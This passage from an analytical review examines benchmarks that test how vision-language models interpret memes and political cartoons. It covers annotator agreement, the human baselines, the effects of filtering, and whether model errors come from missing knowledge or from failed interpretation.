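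MemeQA's human scores also suggest that plenty of disagreement remains after a single check. The two people who took the finished test scored only 66.7% on background knowledge, although a previous annotator had agreed with the key on all of those questions. Their scores were low partly because questions with several correct options were scored strictly and the image-free filter had removed many easy questions.

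Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding check, in which two people explained 150 MemeBench memes without seeing the references. A third person, who had written neither the references nor the new explanations, then compared them. The new explanations were fully compatible with 124 references and partly compatible with 23, agreeing on the core reading but differing in inessential ways. These 147 references make up the 98% that Wang and colleagues report. The other three conflicted with the new explanations, so the third person consulted outside sources and had those references revised.

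Free explanation is a better test than multiple choice because readers can give interpretations that nobody thought to list. The result is good evidence that most of the references are not one annotator's eccentric readings. But three conflicts in 150 memes gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.7% to 5.7% for the conflict rate. If the rest of the benchmark is like the sample, roughly 20 more memes have a conflicting reference that nobody has revised. The 98% agreement rate also depends on one person's judgment about which differences are inessential.

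The two readers, like the original annotator, were bilingual and familiar with online meme culture. That background suits them to judge memes about anime and video games, which make up half of MemeBench. Only 5.4% of its memes concern public life, so a proportional sample of 150 would contain about eight, far too few to tell whether people would agree as readily about political satire.

### Asking another audience

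An answer key that everyone in one culture accepts may not describe how people elsewhere read the same image. In *MemeBridge*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to contribute ten memes each, explain each one and guess how people from other cultures might misunderstand it. Four other Americans rated each explanation and labelled the meme's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Filtering left 621 memes.

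Chinese participants then labelled the memes and picked one of three explanations: the contributor's own, the misunderstanding the contributor had predicted, or a wrong one written by GPT-4. They chose the contributor's explanation 58.8% of the time, GPT-4's 24.0%, and the predicted misunderstanding only 17.1%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Americans are often wrong about how other people will misread their memes.

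That is plausible, but GPT-4 may have written more convincing wrong answers. The only misreadings participants could choose were also the two they were given, and their own might have been different. A study like Wang and colleagues', in which people explain the memes in their own words, would show what participants thought the memes meant.

The 58.8% also doesn't cleanly measure a cultural gap, because the paper gives no score for Americans on the same questions. The Chinese participants did slightly better on memes that GPT-4o had classified as requiring cultural knowledge (59.7%) than on the others (54.0%), though this difference could be due to chance. Their sentiment labels did follow the expected pattern, matching the key less often on the cultural memes (43.5%) than on the others (53.0%).

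The sentiment key is weak. On average, 66.2% of the four American raters chose a meme's most common label. Random labelling would have produced an average of 59%, because with four raters and three labels, at least two raters must always agree. The Chinese participants' overall score of 45.0% therefore shouldn't be compared with 100%. Even a new American rater would probably match the key less than 66% of the time, because the 66% includes the votes that decided the key. Some of the apparent gap between cultures is ordinary disagreement about a meme's sentiment.

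### Can people agree on a wrong key?

If several people independently give the same answer, it is unlikely to be a careless error. If each of three annotators misreads one cartoon in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will misread the same cartoon only once in a thousand.

But annotators' mistakes are often related. Three people who have never heard of the "green shoots" slogan will all miss the allusion and agree perfectly. Guidelines can also lead annotators to agree on wrong labels. A rule that every drawing of a politician is satire would be easy to follow and could produce a kappa of 1, but the answer key would be wrong about every respectful portrait.

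The student annotators for *BanglaMemeX* may have shared an understanding of one label that differed from its written definition. Their agreement was highest, with a kappa of 0.81, for "hateful offensive", which the guidelines define as hate or discrimination based on group membership. But the paper illustrates this label with a meme that attacks one man for his appearances on Indian television and his remarks against Bangladesh. From that description, the meme belongs under "very offensive", the label for aggressive attacks that aren't necessarily hate speech. Kappa can't detect this kind of mismatch because it compares annotators only with one another.

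Low agreement among annotators is more informative than high agreement. If people can't reproduce a label, a model's failure to match it means little. High agreement removes that worry, but checking whether the answer key is right requires evidence from outside the group, such as a statement by the artist or answers from readers with a different background.

### What filtering removes

Researchers often raise agreement by dropping the items people disagree about. This removes mistakes, but it also removes images that readers interpret differently for good reasons, and many of those images are political.

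Sirotkina has evidence that political division over images is stable. She collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 American adults. When she split the respondents at random into two halves, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of each image correlated at 0.74 between the halves, compared with only 0.20 for the gap between women and men. This shows that a team that filters out disagreement on labels such as sentiment or offensiveness would remove partisan disagreement along with the noise. The ratings measure people's attitudes, not what they thought the images meant, so they don't show that Democrats and Republicans interpret images differently.

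Requiring reviewers to agree on an answer could remove many contested images from a benchmark. Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate images, 300 of them political, and that half of the political images and a tenth of the others are contested. Each reviewer accepts the proposed answer 60% of the time for a contested image and 95% of the time for any other. If the team keeps only images for which at least four of five reviewers accept the answer, it would keep 98% of the uncontested images but only 34% of the contested ones. Political images would fall from 30% of the collection to 24%, and contested images from 22% to 9%. Most of the remaining political images would be uncontested.

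The filter would also raise the human baseline. If new participants accepted the answers as often as the reviewers did, they would score 87% on the original collection and 92% on the filtered one, with no change in their ability.

### What a human score means

People averaged 90.3% on II-Bench, where at least four of five reviewers had approved each question. The average therefore measures how often people choose answers that most reviewers had already approved. If new participants' answers followed the reviewers' judgements, the review alone would put the average between 80% and 100%.

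Liu and colleagues revised disputed questions instead of discarding them. Like discarding, revising can make a test less contentious, because it replaces the question that divided people while keeping the cartoon in the benchmark. For example, "Whom does the cartoonist blame?" might become "What does the plastic plant represent?"

The 90.3% measures how often participants matched the key, not how well people understand cartoons in general. The missing 9.7% could come from carelessness, gaps in knowledge or defensible readings that were marked wrong. A model that scored 95% would match the key more often than the average participant, but wouldn't necessarily understand cartoons better. The comparison is more useful when a model is far behind. Gemini 1.5 Pro trailed people by 16 points on the same questions. Most readers agreed on the answers, so differences of opinion are unlikely to explain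 such a large gap.

A human baseline also depends on who takes the test. MemeBench reports a baseline of 83.0%, with a 95% interval of 77.7% to 87.7%, but it comes from two people whom the researchers chose partly for their familiarity with memes. The interval doesn't account for how much the score would change with two other people. MemeBench also compares their score on 150 memes with the leading model's score on all 1,253, which is reasonable only if the sample is as difficult as the full set.

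In *MemeBridge*, GPT-4o chose the right explanation 75.4% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the Chinese participants. Those participants were reading memes from another country, so the result does not show that the model understands memes better than humans in general. A benchmark of political cartoons would be more informative if it reported separate scores for each cartoon's intended readers, people from elsewhere, and supporters and opponents of its target.

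### One answer or several

A single correct answer makes scoring simple, and for many images it is also accurate. Wang and colleagues' readers rarely produced a conflicting interpretation. A model that mistakes the plastic plant for a living one has missed a detail, not found an alternative reading, and a test that accepted every reading would not detect the error.

Sirotkina argues that a single label is the wrong goal when people evaluate an image. She distinguishes weak perspectivism, which treats some annotators as more reliable than others but still produces one answer, from strong perspectivism, which keeps the full range of answers and treats correctness as relative to a group. She recommends the weak form for factual questions and the strong form for evaluations such as sentiment, and warns that using the strong form on factual questions can make noise look like real differences in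 perspective.

To show that group differences are predictable, she trained a program to predict from an image alone whether two groups would rate it similarly. On new images, it was right 78.9% of the time for liberals and conservatives and 68.7% for Democrats and Republicans, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are for whichever outcome was harder to predict. The basic version did little better than guessing for groups defined by characteristics such as age or gender.

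This is a good reason to use audience-specific labels for questions of attitude, but it doesn't settle how to label meaning. Whether the cartoon attacks the politician is closer to a factual question than whether the attack is fair. "Offensive" and "funny" are evaluations, so anyone who includes them in a benchmark should state whose evaluations they are.

When a cartoon has more than one defensible meaning, the simplest solution is for researchers to accept several answers. For the plastic-plant cartoon, they could accept both sham reform and drought while still rejecting the tribute. They could also write a separate key for each audience, with a question such as "How would readers in the dry region understand this?" They would have to ask those readers, since MemeBridge's contributors were often wrong when they guessed. Telling a model to imitate an audience isn't a safe substitute. When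 Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a native Chinese person, it still chose the American explanation 72.3% of the time, far more often than the Chinese participants did.

Researchers can also score a model against the whole distribution of answers. Suppose 60% of readers see a sham reform, 30% see drought and 10% see a tribute. If *p* is the share of readers who give each answer and *q* is the share the model predicts, one measure of the model's error is

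*D* = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

A model that predicts the readers' actual split of 60%, 30% and 10% has an error of 0, while one that predicts everybody will see a sham reform has an error of 0.4. A single-answer key would give the second model full marks, although its prediction leaves out the disagreement among readers.

A distribution of answers includes people's mistakes as well as their perspectives. If the 10% who see a tribute overlooked the plastic leaves, a model would have to predict that mistake to get a perfect score. Researchers should point out such details and let people answer again before calculating the shares.

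They would also need many more readers. With five readers per image, the margin of error on a 60% share is about 43 points, so the distribution would be nearly useless. With 65 readers, roughly the number who rated each of Sirotkina's images, it is about 12 points, but a benchmark of 1,000 images would then need 65,000 readings. It would be more practical to start with a few readers for every image and recruit the rest only for images they disagree on.

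## What the scores say about seeing, knowing and interpreting

People often conclude from these tests that vision-language models can see but can't interpret, reasoning that the models describe pictures accurately but get the meaning wrong. *MetaphorStar* starts from a version of this claim, that models excel at recognising objects and describing scenes but fail to infer what a scene implies.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a missing fact can cause the same failure. Suppose the man in the plastic-plant cartoon is a caricature of a real minister, and the pot is labelled with a bill number instead of the word "reform". A reader who has never heard of the bill can describe the drawing in detail and still not know what the cartoonist accuses the minister of. A sentence explaining the bill would help that reader, but not someone who couldn't work out why a cartoonist would show a man watering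 plastic.

### MemeBench's 26 models

MemeBench can help separate these failures because its two model judges check each explanation for visual clues, identities, background knowledge and reasoning. An answer succeeds only if it passes all four checks. Wang and colleagues published results for 26 models in July 2026. The table shows the share of answers that passed each check for a selection of these models.

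| | Success | Visual clues | Identities | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (150 memes) | 83.0% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.3% | 92.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 76.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 53.7% | 86.0% | 68.7% | 65.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.9% | 72.5% | 58.7% | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 38.3% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37.9% | 71.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
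| Qwen3-VL-235B (Instruct) | 14.5% | 53.2% | 30.6% | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 2.6% | 35.6% | 12.5% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| LLaVA-OV-8B-RL | 0.4% | 18.8% | 9.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

Companies have released newer models since then, so these figures are a record of mid-2026 and not a limit on what models can do.

The claim that models describe images well fits Gemini-3.1-Pro, which came within five points of people on visual clues. It fits GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-5 less well, which each missed or misdescribed something the checklist required in more than a quarter of the memes. The claim is wrong for the small open models, at least by this strict standard.

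All 26 models passed the visual part more often than the knowledge part, by 14.6 to 29.0 points. The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Gemini-3.1-Pro's gap was 22.6 points, but only 9.9 points when GPT-5.1 graded alone. GPT-5.1 also passed every model more often on knowledge than on naming the characters.

Models with similar success rates can have different strengths. Claude-Opus-5 and Kimi-K2.5 are practically tied, but Claude described more of what was visible and Kimi identified more of the characters and works. Searching the web for a character's name would presumably help Claude more than Kimi.

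The subject of the meme matters even more. Claude-Opus-5 succeeded on 23.4% of the memes about anime, comics and games, but on 70.6% of those about public life. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 32.2% to 64.7%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 52.1% to 75.0%. There are only 68 public-life memes, so each of those scores has a margin of error of 10 or 11 points, but the differences for Claude and GPT are far larger than that. A model that couldn't interpret memes at all would do badly on both kinds. These results look more like those of a reader who follows the news and doesn't play video games. (The jokes about public life may also be simpler, which nobody has checked.)

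### Missing facts or failed reasoning?

The most direct evidence that knowledge is the problem is that models rarely had the facts and still missed the point. Wang and colleagues found that a median of 2.2% of responses across the 26 models had the right identities and knowledge but the wrong reasoning. Answers that named the characters but lacked some of the required background were much more common, at 13.0%.

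The 2.2% is low partly because weak models rarely had the right facts. Wang and colleagues published how often each combination of passes and failures occurred, so we can look at only the answers with correct identities and knowledge. Among those, the strong models rarely got the reasoning wrong (3% of the time for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 4% for Claude-Opus-5 and 6% for GPT-5.6-Sol). InternVL3.5-38B got it wrong 34% of the time and LLaVA-OV-8B-RL about 65%, although the last figure comes from only about 21 answers. The weak models often failed to explain the joke even when they had the facts, so the common argument may be partly right for them.

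Even for the strong models, these figures probably overstate how much of the problem is knowledge, because all four parts of each checklist came from the same reference explanation. One Chinese meme shows glowing feet in sandals under the caption "When you are on a bus but have nothing to grab onto". The feet are from the manga *Naruto*, in which ninjas stick to walls by concentrating an energy called chakra in their soles. The knowledge part requires this fact, and the reasoning part requires the idea that a passenger would need such powers to stay upright, which a model can't explain without mentioning it. Explaining the joke therefore supplies most of the required knowledge, and a model that lacks the fact fails both parts.

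A failure to interpret can also look like a lack of knowledge. The model might have learned how the ninjas in *Naruto* stick to walls, but fail to connect this to a bus. Asked for the background a reader needs, it might then describe the plot of the series and leave out the technique. The judges would mark the knowledge as missing, when the model had failed to identify which knowledge was relevant.

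Passing one part of the test doesn't always depend on passing the others. Across the 26 models, all 16 possible combinations of passes and failures occurred, including answers that passed only on reasoning. In about 11% of its answers, Gemini-3.1-Pro explained the joke to both judges' satisfaction but missed at least one required fact. Some of these cases may be grading errors. In others, the checklist seems to have included facts that a reader doesn't need to get the joke, which would make the models appear to know less than they do.

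Asking the model about the facts separately would settle many of these cases. If it correctly answers how ninjas in *Naruto* walk up walls, it wasn't missing that fact. If it answers incorrectly, a researcher could supply the fact with the meme, without explaining the joke, and test whether the model then interprets the meme correctly.

### What web search repaired and broke

Wang and colleagues ran a looser version of that experiment, in which models got help from the web. The model first writes the text in the image, a short description and its guesses at the characters' names. A program compares these with about 5,000 records of characters and memes from Moegirl, a Chinese encyclopedia of anime and games, and Know Your Meme, an English database. It keeps up to five close matches and uses them to search for the meme's origin. The model then gets the image again with the search results and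 writes its explanation.

| | Success before | Success after | Failures repaired | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.3% | 63.9% | 26.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.9% | 47.8% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37.9% | 45.3% | 20.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Instruct) | 14.5% | 19.7% | 9.2% | 18.1% |

The net gains hide many changes in both directions. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the search turned about 130 failed explanations into successes and nearly 90 successful ones into failures. Some of these changes would have happened without the search. When Wang and colleagues told Gemini to think aloud, without giving it new information, 16.3% of its failures became successes and 10.5% of its successes became failures. On that comparison, the search results account for perhaps ten percentage points of the 26.5% of failures that became successes with search.

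Strong models may mainly lack facts even though they gained only four to seven points from search, because the search didn't supply most of the missing facts. The share of answers that met the knowledge criterion rose by only 4.1 to 5.0 points, and Gemini-3.1-Pro still lacked at least one required fact in about a quarter of the memes. The small gain is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform with the right information.

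The successful repairs are hard to interpret too. A search for the origin of a meme can easily turn up a page that explains the joke, and if the model copies that explanation, its success doesn't show that it lacked only a fact. Looking up the characters first did help, since an ordinary web search with the same number of queries gave success rates 2.0 to 3.7 points lower.

Search also made the descriptions worse. All four models passed the visual part less often with search results, and Qwen3-VL-235B lost nine points. Wang and colleagues looked at explanations that had gone from right to wrong and suspect that the retrieved text crowded out details of the image. For the plastic-plant cartoon, a model that retrieved a page about the minister's bill might describe the legislation at length and omit that the plant is plastic.

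### The case for interpretation as the bottleneck

Liang and colleagues reach a different conclusion in their survey, also from July 2026, where they call interpretation and reasoning "the central bottleneck". They compared ten open models and GPT-4o on twelve tasks from seven existing benchmarks, and took the human scores from the original papers. These are the tasks with human scores:

| Task | Survey's category | Chance | Best model | People |
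|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero, villain or victim in a meme (ExHVV) | Recognition | 33% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Is the image funny? (HumorDB) | Recognition | 50% | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| Choose the moral (YesBut V2) | Interpretation | 25% | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| Choose the title (YesBut V2) | Interpretation | 25% | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| Choose the *New Yorker* caption | Interpretation | 20% | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| MemeQA | Interpretation | 11% | 60.4% | 81.9% |

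The models score below people on every interpretation task and also on HumorDB, which involves judging whether an image is funny and which the survey counts as recognition. Lucky guesses make HumorDB look easier than it is. Corrected for guessing, the best model scores 49% on it and people score 70%, a gap of 21 points. The corrected gap for choosing a moral is only 9 points, and MemeQA is the only interpretation task with a wider gap than HumorDB.

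The survey's task categories are also debatable. It counts naming the villain of a meme as recognition, but a model has to identify the target and the stance to do this, which is interpretation by most definitions. The best model nearly matched people on this task. The survey also counts choosing the next panel of a manga as recognition, although this requires an inference about the story. That task had the lowest average score in the table. Moving both tasks to interpretation would have a mixed effect on the survey's case, since one move would help it and the other would hurt it.

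#### Larger models that can't count

Two of the larger models have scores that are hard to believe. Google's Gemma-4-31B and InternVL3.5-38B both scored about 13% on counting the characters in a manga panel, while the other open models scored between 85% and 95%. The smaller InternVL3.5-8B scored 90.9%, and a version nearly five times as large is unlikely to be so much worse at counting. The 38B version also described images better than the 8B version in MemeBench.

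A more likely cause is that the scoring program couldn't read many of their answers. Two unrelated models also scored within a tenth of a point of each other, which is suspicious. Liang and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable.

The same fault could have affected the interpretation tasks. InternVL3.5-38B chose the right *New Yorker* caption 34.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the 8B model in the same family, and Gemma chose it 22.3% of the time, barely above chance. The table is therefore not a reliable basis for ranking InternVL3.5-38B and Gemma. The gaps between people and the best models don't depend on these two, because neither was the best on any task.

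#### What the MemeQA column measures

Liang and colleagues label their MemeQA column as fill-in-the-blank questions, but its scores for GPT-4o (59.6%) and people (81.9%) equal the averages Nguyen and colleagues reported for all eleven question types. On the two fill-in-the-blank types alone, GPT-4o scored 64.8% and 68.3%, and people scored about 91%.

The label is probably wrong for the other models as well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 39.6% in the survey, which is close to its predecessor's 38.1% average over all question types and well below the 52% to 54% its predecessor scored on fill-in-the-blank questions. If the survey used only fill-in-the-blank questions for the newer models, it compared them with the wrong human score, and the true gap is about 31 points instead of 21. If it used all the types, the column mixes interpretation with questions about what is visible and who the target is.

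MemeQA's scores by question type are better evidence for the survey's view than the average score is. GPT-4o was only 5.6 points behind people in selecting the background facts a meme relies on, but 38.3 points behind in selecting its intent. That is about three fewer correct answers out of 54 on background and 18 fewer out of 47 on intent. Even with so few questions, the gap on intent is much too large to be chance.

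GPT-4o scored close to people on background, but this doesn't quite show that it knew nearly as much as they did. The question lists the facts, so a model has to recognise the relevant ones rather than recall them. People also scored only 66.7% under the strict marking, which left little room for GPT-4o to fall behind. Still, missing facts can't easily explain GPT-4o's poor performance on intent, because people found almost all of those questions easy.

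The results of the two benchmarks are compatible. MemeQA tested a model from 2024 on memes mostly about American politics and other subjects that are well covered in any large model's training data. MemeBench requires knowing thousands of obscure names, and the best models it tested are two years newer. An older model could plausibly misread the intent of a meme about a subject it knew well, while a newer one explains almost any joke once it has the facts. Running the newer models on MemeQA's intent questions would test this explanation.

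### II-Bench and its Chinese counterpart

Earlier tests of what images imply also found a gap between models and people. In Liu and colleagues' 2024 tests on II-Bench, the best model scored 74.8% and people averaged 90.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet later reached 80.9%, according to *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduced CII-Bench, a harder test of the same kind with images from the Chinese internet.

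CII-Bench has 800 questions, each with six options, about 698 images chosen from an initial 17,695. The subjects include daily life, society and politics, and 130 of the images represent traditional Chinese culture, including famous paintings. One painting shows a solitary figure looking up in a snowy landscape. The options for its meaning include detachment from worldly matters, longing for spring, and sorrow at not finding a kindred spirit.

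| | All questions | Daily life | Society | Traditional culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 78.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.4% | 61.7% | 68.0% | 59.9% |
| GLM-4V | 60.9% | 55.0% | 66.5% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.1% | 60.0% | 62.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 54.1% | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 53.3% |

Models scored much lower here than on II-Bench. GPT-4o fell from 72.6% to 54.1%, and Qwen-VL-Max from 74.8% to 56.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Chinese images, which they say tend to have richer scenes and deeper meanings. But people's scores fell too, by 12 points, so harder questions or a less reliable answer key could explain most of the drop. The gap between GPT-4o and people grew by about six points, and the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and people grew by two.

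#### Is traditional culture the weak point?

Zhang and colleagues say models do worst on traditional culture and lack a deep knowledge of it, but their table gives only limited support for this. Traditional culture was the lowest-scoring subject for four of the 18 models, while daily life was the lowest for 11. People also found traditional culture the hardest. Qwen2-VL-72B trailed them by only 6 points there, its smallest gap of the six subjects, and by 19 points on daily life.

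Three Chinese PhD students took the test, and the best of them scored 66.7% on traditional culture. They may not have known enough about painting, but a figure alone in the snow could well suggest both loneliness and detachment, and even an expert couldn't tell which one the question writer preferred.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe all 130 paintings and then mark its own descriptions against human-written ones. The marking standard covered surface information, aesthetic features, brushwork, cultural history and deeper meaning. Three PhD students also marked the descriptions and agreed with GPT-4o 98% of the time. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o picks up surface information but misses the underlying culture. However, their main results give each group of paintings a single mark instead of one for each of the five aspects, so a low mark could equally come from poor descriptions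 of the brushwork.

Their analysis of 100 wrong answers by GPT-4o suggests that missing knowledge was a minor cause. Expert annotators attributed only 16% of the errors to missing cultural background. In 36% of cases, GPT-4o had overlooked something in the image, more often text than a visual detail. It could often answer correctly when asked about that detail directly, which suggests that it had seen the detail but not used it in its interpretation. Another 25% were over-interpretations, where it chose a grand or abstract meaning over a narrower correct one.

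The equivalent analysis for II-Bench covered GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. Misunderstood metaphors were the largest category, at 36%, but Liu and colleagues include cases where the model lacked the necessary knowledge, so we can't tell from that figure how many were failures of interpretation. Misread or overlooked details made up 32%, so leading models in 2024 didn't reliably see what was in these images either.

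### Chinese and English memes

Scores on MemeBench also differ widely between languages. Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded on 76.7% of the English memes and 49.9% of the Chinese ones. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 53.4% and 33.1%. Kimi-K2.5, from a Chinese company, also did better in English, at 46.6% against 32.4%. Gemini's scores differed by only 5 points for visual clues, but by 20 for identities and 22 for knowledge.

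These scores don't isolate the effect of language. The Chinese memes came from Bilibili, a video site popular with anime fans, and the English ones from Reddit and the meme site ImgFlip. Anime, comics and games account for 59% of the Chinese memes but 36% of the English ones, and models score lowest on those subjects.

The mix of subjects does not explain most of the gap. On memes about anime, comics and games alone, the gap shrinks from 27 to 18 points for Gemini and from 20 to 6 for GPT-5.6-Sol, and 6 points is small enough to be chance. But Wang and colleagues' figures imply a gap of about 29 points for Gemini and 26 for GPT-5.6-Sol on all the other subjects together. If half the memes in each language were about anime, comics and games, the overall gaps would still be roughly 24 and 16 points.

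The remaining gap could come from how well known the references are. An English meme might refer to a Marvel film discussed on millions of web pages, while a Bilibili joke may be familiar mainly to the site's users. The checklists could also be stricter in one language, and the models got a Chinese prompt for the Chinese memes. A fairer comparison would match memes by how often their characters appear online, or at least use the same questions in English for the Chinese memes.

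### Emotion hints and step-by-step reasoning

Researchers have also tried to find out what models lack by changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues told each model whether an II-Bench image was positive, neutral or negative in tone. Scores rose for 16 of the 20 models, and the average over all 20 rose by about one point. They concluded that models don't understand emotion well enough.

The hint may only help models eliminate options. In one CII-Bench item, a comic character repeatedly tries to put out a candle with a feather. Two of the six options praise his perseverance or his imagination. A model that knows the image is negative can discard both without understanding the comic any better, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 17% to 25%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this effect. In their own test, the hint helped 12 of 18 models, and the average gain was under one point.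 Neither team gave people the same hint, so we can't tell whether models benefit more than a human reader would.

Step-by-step prompts lowered the scores of 16 of the 20 models on II-Bench and 16 of the 18 on CII-Bench. On II-Bench, many of the lost points came from answers that didn't name an option. This explains less of the drop on CII-Bench, where most models gave fewer unreadable answers with the step-by-step prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that models rejected correct answers after reading too much into the image. GLM-4V, a Chinese commercial model, fell from 60.9% to 48.8%.

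In MemeBench, telling models to think aloud lowered success by up to 3.1 points and never raised it by more than a fraction of a point. This is a weak test because the ordinary prompt already told models to analyse the image "step-by-step" under four headings.

Models trained to reason at length also give mixed results. In Liang and colleagues' survey, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 17 points higher than the ordinary version at detecting dark humour, but 4 points lower at choosing a comic's moral and 12 points lower on MemeQA. Liang and colleagues say they kept the original settings, which for MemeQA include a ten-token limit on answers, so that limit may explain the lower MemeQA score.

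All this fits the knowledge explanation, but it would also fit a model that is bad at interpretation. A model that doesn't know how ninjas walk up walls won't learn it by thinking longer about the *Naruto* meme, and thinking longer might not help a model interpret the meme either.

Training has had more effect than prompting. *MetaphorStar* argues that models already have the reasoning ability these images require and that reinforcement learning can bring it out. Reinforcement learning on only 100 images raised its 7B model's multiple-choice score from 46% to 74%. That is too few images to teach the model many facts about the world, so missing knowledge is unlikely to have caused most of its earlier errors. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, though, which the training also rewarded.
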